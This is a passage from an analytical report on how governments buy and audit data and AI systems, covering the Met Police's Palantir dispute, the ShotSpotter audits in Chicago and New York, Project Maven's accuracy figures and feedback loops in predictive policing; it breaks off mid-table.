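The Met had to cut 1,150 posts to balance its budget by March 2027, and the new system was meant to allow about 500 of those cuts in support functions. Jukes also warned that without the system, those 500 would have to come from frontline services. Susan Hall, who chairs the London Assembly's police committee, wanted proof, and in a letter that July, Hall (2026) pointed out that the deputy mayor had seen only the headline areas for cuts and none of the data behind them.

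### An extension, a lawsuit and a new competition

A month after blocking the large contract, MOPAC let the Met continue the pilot for another 12 months. The force awarded this work directly to Palantir for £1,959,996, according to Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*. That is exactly four times the pilot's price of £489,999, which suggests that this price covered three months. If the second three months cost the same, the whole pilot came to about £980,000, nearly twice the limit for approval. Jukes said the force had stayed within its delegated powers when it extended the pilot.

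The extension kept the Met from losing a working tool, but it will give Palantir another year to learn the force's data while its rivals prepare their bids. The Met had hoped to finish a new competition within three months. Instead it invited companies to a first briefing in September. The Met expects the procurement to run through early 2027 and may split the work into several purchases, according to its official notice, *Unified Operational Analytics*. Splitting the work would make it easier for smaller companies to compete and for the Met to replace one part later.

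Palantir sued, arguing that the mayor's office had wrongly considered its "values and ethics", according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026). The company had some basis for this. Before the decision, a spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had said that Khan was concerned about spending public money on firms that "act contrary to London's values". Khan was going to have his texts and emails searched for the case, and the court had planned a full hearing for January 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Mayor of London will have text messages and emails searched*.

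The two sides settled on 14 October. MOPAC said it had not based its decision on Palantir's values or ethics, and accepted that reports of the spokesperson's remark could have given the wrong impression. Palantir may bid in the new competition. The case is thought to have cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million, according to Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*. That is more than the price of the pilot's extension. Because of the settlement, no judge decided whether City Hall could have refused a supplier on ethical grounds.

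### What each control could stop

| Control | What it stopped | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (New York) | Palantir could not hold on to the customer | The department struggled to get its analysis in a usable form |
| Court (Germany) | Police may not run very broad searches without an identifiable danger | States kept Palantir, and others joined them |
| Spending approval (London) | The Met could not sign a £50 million deal after considering one supplier | The pilot went ahead without approval, and Palantir stayed |

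The German ruling applies most widely, because it covers any supplier as well as software that the states develop themselves. But it required a lawsuit, and by then Hesse's police had been using the system for more than five years. London's control worked within weeks, but whether it applies depends on the size of the purchase, so a cheap pilot can avoid it.

Jukes wants an independent review of the £500,000 limit, which equals 0.0125% of the Met's budget and covers many routine purchases. He has a point, since checking every order for vehicles or licences would slow the force down for little benefit. MOPAC could raise the limit for those purchases and still require approval for any pilot that connects the force's main databases, whatever it costs. It could then ask about rival products and the cost of leaving before the Met's staff came to rely on the system's answers.

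## Can a government audit a system it has bought?

In its public case for its £50 million system, the Met gave no figure for how often the software would rank an important report too low. Finding that figure requires an audit, and a government's ability to do one depends largely on what its contract lets it see and what its own staff write down.

### What an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to check software that lists the patients who are ready to go home. The hospital first needs a claim about the software that could turn out to be false. "Improves patient flow" is too vague to test, but a doctor could check whether at least 95% of the patients on the list are fit to leave.

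Next, the auditors need access to the list and, ideally, a way to test the software with their own cases. They also need logs of what the software showed and when, which version was running, and what staff did next. Without logs, a patient the software wrongly listed on Tuesday morning may have disappeared from the screen by the time anybody checks.

The auditors then have to compare the list with what was really true, which is often the hardest part. The hospital could ask its doctors who was fit to leave, but doctors who have already seen the list may just agree with it. The software would then look accurate partly because they had copied its answers. To avoid this, some doctors would have to assess patients without seeing the list.

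An audit needs people who understand both statistics and hospital wards, and for a police or military system they also need security clearance. The auditors need the right to publish, or at least to report to somebody who can act on a bad result. They also need to finish before ministers choose the next supplier, and the NHS evaluation, due in 2029, may be too late for that.

### What each kind of access shows

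*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much of a system the auditor can see. The last column applies this scheme to the invented discharge list.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit cases and look at the answers | How often the software wrongly lists a patient, among the cases tried |
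| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as probabilities | Whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing |
| White-box | Examine the whole model, search it for failures and retrain it | A rare combination of records that makes it fail |
| Outside-the-box | Read the source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | That the developer trained it at a hospital with few elderly patients |

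Black-box testing is limited because auditors can't try every possible input. They have to guess which cases matter and may miss the ones that cause trouble. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see the model and the documents as well, and to state what access they had so that readers can judge how much a clean result means.

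*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with a system's outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives evidence about how the actual system behaves. The same method works for any kind of model and exposes less of the supplier's property. The paper leaves open the question of when auditors need more access.

How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. A hospital can learn how often the model's discharge list is wrong by comparing it with a good record of which patients were fit to leave. To find out why the list is wrong, or whether the model has a rare and dangerous flaw, the hospital will probably need to look inside the model. Looking inside is not enough by itself, either. The Fraunhofer institute's review of Palantir's code could not measure errors because it was done without real police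 records.

Documents may be especially useful for auditing data platforms, since much of what they do follows ordinary rules that engineers wrote. An auditor who reads the rule for counting free beds can see at once whether it includes beds that still need cleaning. Working this out from the bed count alone could take hundreds of test cases.

### How Chicago's auditors checked 50,176 alerts

ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through microphones around a city. Software flags a bang and works out where it came from, mainly by comparing when the sound reached different sensors. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for the service.

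Chicago's Inspector General, an independent watchdog, examined what happened after each alert. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), found that officers responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The auditors used the city's dispatch records, in which officers enter a code for the outcome of each call, so they did not depend on the company for the data. The auditors did not test the software itself.

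In 4,556 cases, the code pointed to a crime that probably involved a gun. The share depends on what one divides by:

- 4,556 ÷ 50,176 alerts = 9.1%
- 4,556 ÷ 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome = 10.9%

The other 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Even if all of them had led to evidence of a gun crime, the share would be only 25.7%, and the true figure is probably much closer to 10.9%. The auditors also found 8,379 records marked as duplicates and kept nearly all of them in the count. That number is so close to the number of alerts with no outcome that many of those alerts may be second entries for incidents already recorded.

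These figures don't measure how often the alerts are wrong. Officers who find an empty street record the same code whether they arrived too late for a real shooting or a firework set off the alert. Deborah Witzburg, who oversaw the work, said it was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value", as quoted in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). She wanted the police to show that the alerts helped them fight violent crime, but the records did not show this.

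The same records could not show how many gunshots ShotSpotter missed. Every alert belongs in one of four boxes, or would have if the system had sent it:

| | Somebody fired a gun | Nobody fired a gun |
|---|---|---|
| **ShotSpotter sent an alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **ShotSpotter sent no alert** | Missed gunshot | Correct silence |

Chicago's auditors started from a list of 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, which doesn't show how many gunshots the system missed. To count the misses, the city would need a source independent of ShotSpotter, such as emergency calls, hospital records of gunshot wounds, or test shots that police fire at known times and places.

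Poor records also made it hard to tell how often an alert led officers to stop somebody. The auditors could match only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a report of a stop. They then searched the remaining stop reports for mentions of ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72. In 13 of these, the officer had named the right alert in the text but filed the report under a different number, so 2.1% is too low.

In 10 of the 72 reports, officers gave the general frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching a person. A false alarm can therefore affect people who walk down the same street weeks later. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the software alone. The sample included only reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, so we cannot tell from it how common the practice was across the city.

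The findings came out in August 2021. The city had already extended the contract the previous December, though it later ended the service.

### What counts as an error?

New York had an independent source for some of the misses. Its police told the company whenever they learned of an outdoor shooting that ShotSpotter had not reported, and the contract used these cases to score the service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula:

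score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

The company had to score at least 90% in each borough. If it fell short in two months of a quarter, it owed the city two weeks' fees for that borough. In Manhattan in February 2022, it sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105 out of 135, or 78%.

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anybody fired a gun. If the company had also sent police to 165 fireworks that month, its score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. The contract would have rewarded the company for these false alerts. There is no evidence that it did this, and a company that kept sending officers to fireworks would soon annoy its customer.

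The formula probably also leaves out many of the shootings that ShotSpotter missed. SoundThinking (2024), in its reply to the Comptroller, cited a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in New York is not reported to 911. If police heard of only a quarter of the shootings that ShotSpotter missed, the true number of misses in Manhattan that February would have been about 120 instead of 30, and the score would have been 47%. This is only an illustration, since police also learn of shootings on patrol, and people are more likely to report a shooting if somebody is hurt. Still, the company can't easily argue both that most gunfire goes unreported and that a score based largely on reports is reliable.

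The auditors then looked at what officers found when they arrived. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be something else (5%), and could not tell in the other 771 cases (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

SoundThinking objected strongly to treating the unconfirmed alerts as failures. It argued that police may be unable to confirm real gunfire because revolvers do not eject their shell casings, people who fire guns tend to leave, and witnesses may be afraid to talk. The company also released recordings of alerts that police had never confirmed, saying anyone could hear they were gunshots. These are good reasons not to call 771 alerts false, but New York City Comptroller Brad Lander described nearly 87% of alerts as false positives in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025).

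The police records show only that between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were real gunfire, so the objection does not establish that the alerts were correct. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), two directors of SoundThinking and its chief executive, wrote in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* that an independent review had put the company's accuracy above 97% across all its customers. They did not explain what the review had counted as an error.

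The company chose which recordings to release, so those recordings show only that some unconfirmed alerts were real. To narrow the range, the city could pick recordings of 200 unconfirmed alerts at random, mix them with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks, and play them all to outside experts who do not know which are which. The experts' mistakes on the known sounds would show how far to trust their judgments on the rest.

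The police offered a different defence, that ShotSpotter gets officers to the scene sooner. The department did not compare response times for ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls, so the auditors matched two sets of records by hand. They found that in June 2023 officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach ShotSpotter alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds to reach 911 calls about outdoor shots. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds could matter to someone who is bleeding, but it is far less than the five minutes that public data had suggested. The police replied that the real gain is larger because people hesitate before they call. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

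Comptroller Lander recommended that the police evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing the contract that December. They refused, saying there was not enough time and that losing the service might endanger the public. In February 2025 Lander declined to register the renewal because of procedural flaws, including an option for an extra year that purchasing rules did not permit. The police had also signed it without the legal approvals that the changed terms required. He can reject contracts only on procedural grounds, so his audit could play no part in the decision. He complained again that the company, SoundThinking, faced no penalty for false alarms. SoundThinking answered that its contracts include performance standards and penalties. They do, but those the auditors described apply to missed shootings.

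### Asking the supplier, or keeping a list

An audit like New York's takes months, so governments also ask suppliers to describe their own products, which is quicker. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local American governments, has a form for this, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions on topics such as training data and test results. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed forms. Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, and the team interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

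Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. More than half (21) gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier that did give a number reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without knowing what was in the test.

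The interviews suggest several reasons why suppliers leave information out of the forms. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable catalogue, so suppliers treat them partly as advertising. They also worry that competitors will read them, and one said he would leave out "our methods". That worry would explain missing details about how a product works better than it would explain missing performance figures, since an error rate reveals very little about the design. Some suppliers also build on another company's model and do not know what went into it.

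These 39 companies were willing to fill in a public form, so they may be more open than most. But a supplier might say more in private to a customer about to sign a contract, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work best for starting that conversation. An agency that reads "high accuracy" on a form can ask how the supplier measured it and ask to run the same test on the agency's own records.

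Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read every entry and coded what it included and left out. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few entries explain how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it is wrong.

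One entry in the register describes Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Yet the entry barely describes how officers treat a flag, so a reader cannot tell whether it starts a search automatically or is one of many things they consider. An auditor would need to know this to work out how much a mistake harms the traveller.

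Das and colleagues studied only the descriptions, not the systems, so an entry with little detail does not prove that the department has no training or testing. Of the systems listed, 44% were still in development, when there may be little to report. More seriously, some systems may be missing from the list. Chinook, software that immigration staff use to process visa applications, does not appear under that name, though it may be listed under another.

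Even so, the register is useful because auditors need to know a system exists before they can ask to examine it. It would be more useful if each entry linked to a test. Canada already requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, but Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment.

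### When the system changes after the audit

Suppose auditors spend March testing a system that summarises intelligence reports, and in April the supplier replaces the language model inside it. The audit now accurately describes only a version that is no longer in use. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that the usual security standards for suppliers assume a customer acquires software, so they fit poorly when the customer sends requests to a live model that the supplier runs.

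Performance can also change without a new model. ShotSpotter's score in Manhattan rose from 78% in February 2022 to 92% in May, fell to 84% in July and reached 93% in November. The company said it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings had caused problems. In the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in every borough. The score has faults, but an audit of February 2022 alone would have poorly described the service the city had a year later.

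An agency's contract can require the supplier to give notice before it changes a model, label each version, and record in the logs which version produced each answer. The agency can then run the same test cases on the new version before staff start using it, and keep the old one if the results are worse. It should keep some of the cases secret so that the supplier cannot prepare for them.

The test set has to be large enough to show whether an update has changed the system's error rate. If an update raises the error rate from 5% to 8%, an agency with 200 test cases would expect about 10 errors before the update and 16 after. Chance alone often moves such a count by three or four, so the agency could not be sure that anything had changed. With 1,000 cases, it would expect about 50 errors before and 80 after, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

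Notices alone are not enough, because a supplier that rents its model from another company may not know when that model changes. Running the tests every month would catch such changes, as well as problems the agency causes itself, for example by connecting a new database.

Testing every update before installing it, however, could leave a known security hole open for weeks. The agency could install security fixes at once and test them afterwards, while holding back new models until they pass. A supplier that serves every customer from one live system may refuse to keep an old version running for one of them, or charge a lot for it. The Pentagon avoided that problem with Claude by running copies that Anthropic could not alter, but it had to wait for approval whenever it wanted a better version.

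### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers reasonably fear losing their designs. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a public agency may reach a competitor through freedom of information laws. A small company that has spent years on one good method could lose its main advantage this way.

An auditor can examine a system's design without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to run any test they like on a model through a controlled connection, without being able to copy it. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality like those in other audited industries. These arrangements cost money and would be excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, but they are easier to justify for software that helps the police decide whom to search.

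Secrecy is a weaker argument against publishing results. New York's police neither accepted nor rejected the Comptroller's recommendation to publish figures such as the share of alerts they confirm. They said people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret it. That can happen, as with Lander's 87%, but the police could reduce the risk by publishing unconfirmed alerts as a separate category and explaining what it means.

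Some details should stay secret. A privacy review by New York University's Policing Project recommended that SoundThinking agree not to share the locations of its sensors, and the company does not tell even the police exactly where they are. As a result, the Comptroller's auditors could check only roughly whether the sensors were in the areas with the most shootings. One auditor cleared to see the locations could have compared them with the shooting records and reported the result without revealing them.

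Military systems are harder to audit, because publishing their error rates may help an enemy. If an army published how often its software overlooks vehicles parked under trees, its opponents could learn to hide their vehicles there. The auditors could give the full results to commanders and to a parliamentary committee with clearance, and publish only the date of the test, the version they tested and whether it met the standard. The public would have to trust the committee, but the supplier would no longer be the only one who knew how well the system worked.

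## Does procurement shape which threats get noticed?

An audit normally tests a system on what its buyer wanted it to find. If an army buys software to spot tanks, auditors can count the tanks it misses, but they probably won't check whether it also misses fishing boats. Critics argue that the choice of system therefore helps determine which dangers officials see at all. That argument has at least six steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

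| Step | How a threat could go unnoticed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | The buyer names some threats and leaves out others | Argued, with examples on both sides |
| Supplier | The company offers what it already sells | Argued, and Maven's history partly contradicts it |
| Data | Staff connect the data that are easiest to get | Measured for Maven, as lower accuracy where it had little training data |
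| Ontology | The system has no category for the threat | Argued, with a few reported examples |
| Threshold | The threat scores too low to trigger an alert | True by design, but agencies rarely publish how much they lose |
| Feedback | Officials look where the system points, and their findings become new data | Simulated, with little evidence from the field |

### What buyers ask for and what suppliers offer

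Project Maven began with the narrow task of analysing drone video for the fight against ISIS and al-Qaeda, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. But Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a history of Maven in 2026, told the Carnegie Endowment that the Pentagon's main worry was a future war with China. The officials behind the project were therefore training the software to find a different enemy from the one that most concerned them.

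A system requested for a narrow purpose can later be used for others. Maven later took in satellite images, text and radar, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was also using it for logistics and budget data, as Croxton reported. Still, the first purpose seems to have had a lasting effect. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes AI's role in other military decisions as "untapped".

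A company with software for linking suspects may also present every security problem as one of linking suspects. But in Maven's case, the buyer changed what the supplier did. Manson told The Wire China that Palantir had little interest in building a visual interface and preferred to process data. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, pressed the company to build one. A buyer with Cukor's budget can do this, but a German state that joins Bavaria's police contract will mostly get what Bavaria chose.

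### How Maven performed outside the desert

Maven's team needed video to train its algorithms, and the most useful came from places where American drones were already flying, mainly in the Middle East. The military had several years of older footage, but the team could not make it work with current systems. When the team tried to build an algorithm to find submarines, it learned that the data did not exist because the navy's submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

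Published figures suggest how much this mattered. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early score, and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) gives a much worse one from the same period. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises test results that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

| When and where | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, 2017 | About 80% accuracy after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
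| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | Success rates of 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

These figures may not all measure the same thing, since "more than half of detections wrong" counts false alarms, while the 60% seems to be the share of real objects the software found. The fall between Afghanistan and the Philippines is the most informative result because the main change was the setting, with people standing in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms also failed to recognise objects in snow.

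Software that detects a smaller share of the objects in each image than human analysts do can still find more overall, because people cannot check everything. If analysts find 84% of the objects in the images they check, but have time for only half the images, they will find 42% overall. Software that finds 60% and checks every image would do better. The analysts would find more only if they could check more than about 71% of the images. The software can also be quicker. In one test, it took less than a second to detect a shepherd whom an analyst had needed 40 seconds to notice as American forces prepared a strike.

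The algorithms' scores began to rise after the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and the companies retrained the algorithms. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that weather changes were making the algorithms worse and worked with developers to improve them. The contract helped because it set goals instead of fixed requirements, and the corps tested new versions in 90-day cycles. But retraining takes time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

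Newer public information is less precise. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, even a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

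### Missing categories and missed alerts

An algorithm may also lack a suitable category for a threat, just as the discharge platform cannot count broken lifts. A rumour that makes villagers leave their homes may be as important as an enemy vehicle, but an algorithm that labels objects in video has no category for it.

In Ukraine, the algorithms could not distinguish a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not assess battle damage. Outsiders cannot tell whether the algorithms lacked a category for destroyed tanks or had been trained on too few pictures of them. More pictures would solve only the second problem. Adding a category is also expensive, since training one algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The US agency that oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

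Even when a category exists, somebody has to set the confidence level at which the software alerts a person. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, 100 square kilometres would yield 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to check them.

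A commander would understandably raise the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that this cuts false detections from 1,000 to 100 and real ones from 50 to 35. The analyst saves more than seven hours, but 15 real vehicles no longer appear on the screen. These are likely to be the kinds that appeared least often in the algorithm's training data, such as vehicles in snow or under trees, so raising the threshold can cause the commander to miss vehicles that the data covered poorly.

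A lower threshold instead leads people to stop checking properly. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The commander also can't always trust the scores. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that a targeting program that seemed to be right 90% of the time was right only about 25% of the time.

### When patrols produce the data

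Some systems are also used to decide where people should look. *Raven Sentry* describes an American program in Afghanistan that used news, social media and satellite images to predict which areas insurgents might attack, so that analysts could concentrate on them. If the analysts' findings then become data for the next prediction, an early mistake can carry over into later predictions.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, but only because officers used to patrol North more. The police have ten patrols, and each finds one crime a week wherever it goes.

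| Week | Patrols divided according to the records | All patrols sent to the district with more recorded crime |
|---|---|---|
| Start | North 60, South 40 (60% in North) | North 60, South 40 (60% in North) |
| 1 | North 66, South 44 (60%) | North 70, South 40 (64%) |
| 5 | North 90, South 60 (60%) | North 110, South 40 (73%) |
| 20 | North 180, South 120 (60%) | North 260, South 40 (87%) |

Dividing patrols according to recorded crime preserves the original mistake forever, and sending them all to the apparent hotspot makes it worse. Every recorded crime is real, but South looks safer because fewer officers, or none, are there to record crimes.

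The best-known studies of this problem are about ten years old and concern much simpler software than police can buy today. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of crime prediction software. To measure drug crime in Oakland, California, without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of people with the same make-up as the real city.

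Lum and Isaac's estimates spread drug use fairly evenly across Oakland. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on these records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the same places.

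This was a simulation, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing. The estimates also assumed that people commit drug crimes near home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, HRDAG, the research group behind the study, replies to critics that home addresses were a reasonable guide because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. The feedback result does not depend on the estimates being right, as HRDAG adds, but it does depend on the assumed 20%.

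*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in the red district and 11% in the black one, the officer will eventually go only to the black district.

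With rates this close, an urn that starts evenly split would have to grow to more than ten billion times its original size before nine in ten balls were black. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues used Oakland's data to simulate patrols in two areas over 1,000 days, gradually discarding old records. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but by the end of the simulation it was receiving 100%.

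Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because they are recorded whether or not a patrol is nearby. With the same Oakland rates and half the weight on reports, the paper's formula assigns the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. However, PredPol's algorithm still seemed vulnerable to the effect in simulations with many reported crimes.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there. In their simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true crime rates. They acknowledge that it may not work if residents in some districts are less willing to call the police.

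### What happened in Los Angeles

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the areas, and the officers did not know which.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the algorithm's areas and the analysts'. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result because they had helped write the paper that introduced the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the finding harder to dismiss.

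The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, while the Oakland simulation covered drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. Both results can therefore be right. The trial also cannot rule out feedback over several years, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions and any distortion in the records could have affected both. If the analysts were already biased, an algorithm that matched them would be biased too.

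Later evidence covers more places but explains less. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real PredPol predictions. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. Without an independent measure of crime, this cannot show that the predictions were wrong. The Markup noted that few independent reviews had been done because the companies had not released their raw data.

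### A waiting-list platform in an outbreak

The NHS uses its national data platform largely to shorten waits and free beds. Somebody watching for a new disease would need different information.

| Question | Waiting-list platform | Disease surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | People whom doctors have referred or admitted | Everyone who may be ill, including people who stay at home |
| What do staff record? | The procedure, its priority and the wait | Symptoms, test results, and where and when the illness began |
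| What is unusual? | A wait longer than the target | More cases than normal for that place and season |
| What about an unknown disease? | There is no procedure to wait for | Analysts look for clusters of unexplained illness |

Suppose a new infection reaches 1,000 people in one region. Fifty see a family doctor, and two go to each of three hospitals. Nobody looking at a platform built on hospital records would find those numbers strange. The 50 visits to family doctors would be a much clearer warning.

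No study has measured whether the NHS platform delayed a warning, so this is an argument about design. The gap matters less if another body is watching for threats, and the UK has a separate one, the UK Health Security Agency. The software itself doesn't cause the gap, since HHS Protect used the same Palantir product to track covid-19. The danger is that officials come to treat the waiting-list platform as a complete picture of the nation's health.

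Data collected for another purpose can also mislead people who track disease. Lum and Isaac cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's internet searches. It missed the 2009 flu pandemic and then predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which prompted people without flu to search for it. If they are right, the system was partly measuring Google's behaviour, much as police software that learns from patrols partly measures police behaviour.

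### Do priorities explain it better?

Perhaps procurement matters less than it seems, because laws, budgets and political priorities determine both what a government buys and what it notices. These factors explain a good deal. Oakland's drug arrests were concentrated in a few areas before anyone ran an algorithm, and Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts often used the same records as the algorithm. Maven was trained on video from the Middle East because the United States was fighting there.

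Priorities do not fully explain which threats get noticed. In Ukraine, commanders badly wanted to see Russian tanks, but the software at first failed to recognise most of them. Fear of China helped to start Maven in 2017, but the big effort to collect images of Chinese ships began six years later. In both cases, priorities determined what the software was meant to detect, but the existing system and its data determined how long it took to adapt.

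The Los Angeles trial is a cleaner test because the law, the budget and the department's priorities were the same on both kinds of day, and only the method of choosing areas changed. This changed where police made arrests, but not the ethnic mix of those arrested. The trial shows that a tool can redirect attention within a city, but not that buying from one company instead of another changes which threats a whole government notices. To test that, researchers would need to compare agencies with similar laws, budgets and problems that bought different systems.

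### Checks a buyer can run

A buyer can plant fake threats and see whether the system finds them. In late 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps used satellite images and an algorithm to look for an inflatable tank on its own base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The tank was in the open, which made the test easy. A harder test would put inflatable tanks under trees, in snow or among wrecked vehicles. A hospital could add invented patients with an unexplained illness to a test copy of its platform.

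If the system finds all 20 planted cases, it could still be missing as many as 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. If 60 are planted and it finds them all, that limit falls to about 5%. The buyer should also give the same cases to staff before the system is installed, while they still remember how to use the old method. Users will compare the two anyway, as the National Academies pointed out in a report on testing Air Force AI.

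GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, according to a Brennan Center report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

The agency should also keep a list of threats the system cannot detect. Each entry should give the reason, such as missing data, no category for the threat or an alert threshold set too high, and name the person who will watch for it by other means. The supplier can help write the list, but nurses, officers and analysts who work outside the system should contribute too. They will not think of everything, so the agency should add to the list whenever an event surprises it.

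An independent source, like the hospital records that could reveal gunshots ShotSpotter missed, can expose gaps that nobody thought to list. Lum and Isaac used a health survey this way. In the example of North and South, the police could send two of their ten patrols to districts chosen at random each week and record those results separately. After a few months, the two districts would show about the same amount of crime per patrol, and the police would know that the 60:40 split was false. The drawback is that the software could direct only eight patrols instead of ten.

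Prediction software can itself help with this kind of check. The Los Angeles Times reported on a crime forecasting tool that also revealed weaker police protection in poorer neighbourhoods of eight large American cities. Its developers hoped cities would share out resources according to need, including by sending someone other than the police to some calls.

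## What expertise must a government keep in-house?

An agency needs its own staff to hide the inflatable tanks used to test the system, keep the list of threats the system cannot detect and count its errors. If only the supplier's engineers can do these jobs, the agency will learn about the system's faults from the company that sells it. The agency does not have to write its own software to avoid this.

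### Six jobs to keep

| Job | What the agency's own staff must be able to do | What goes wrong if only the supplier can do it |
|---|---|---|
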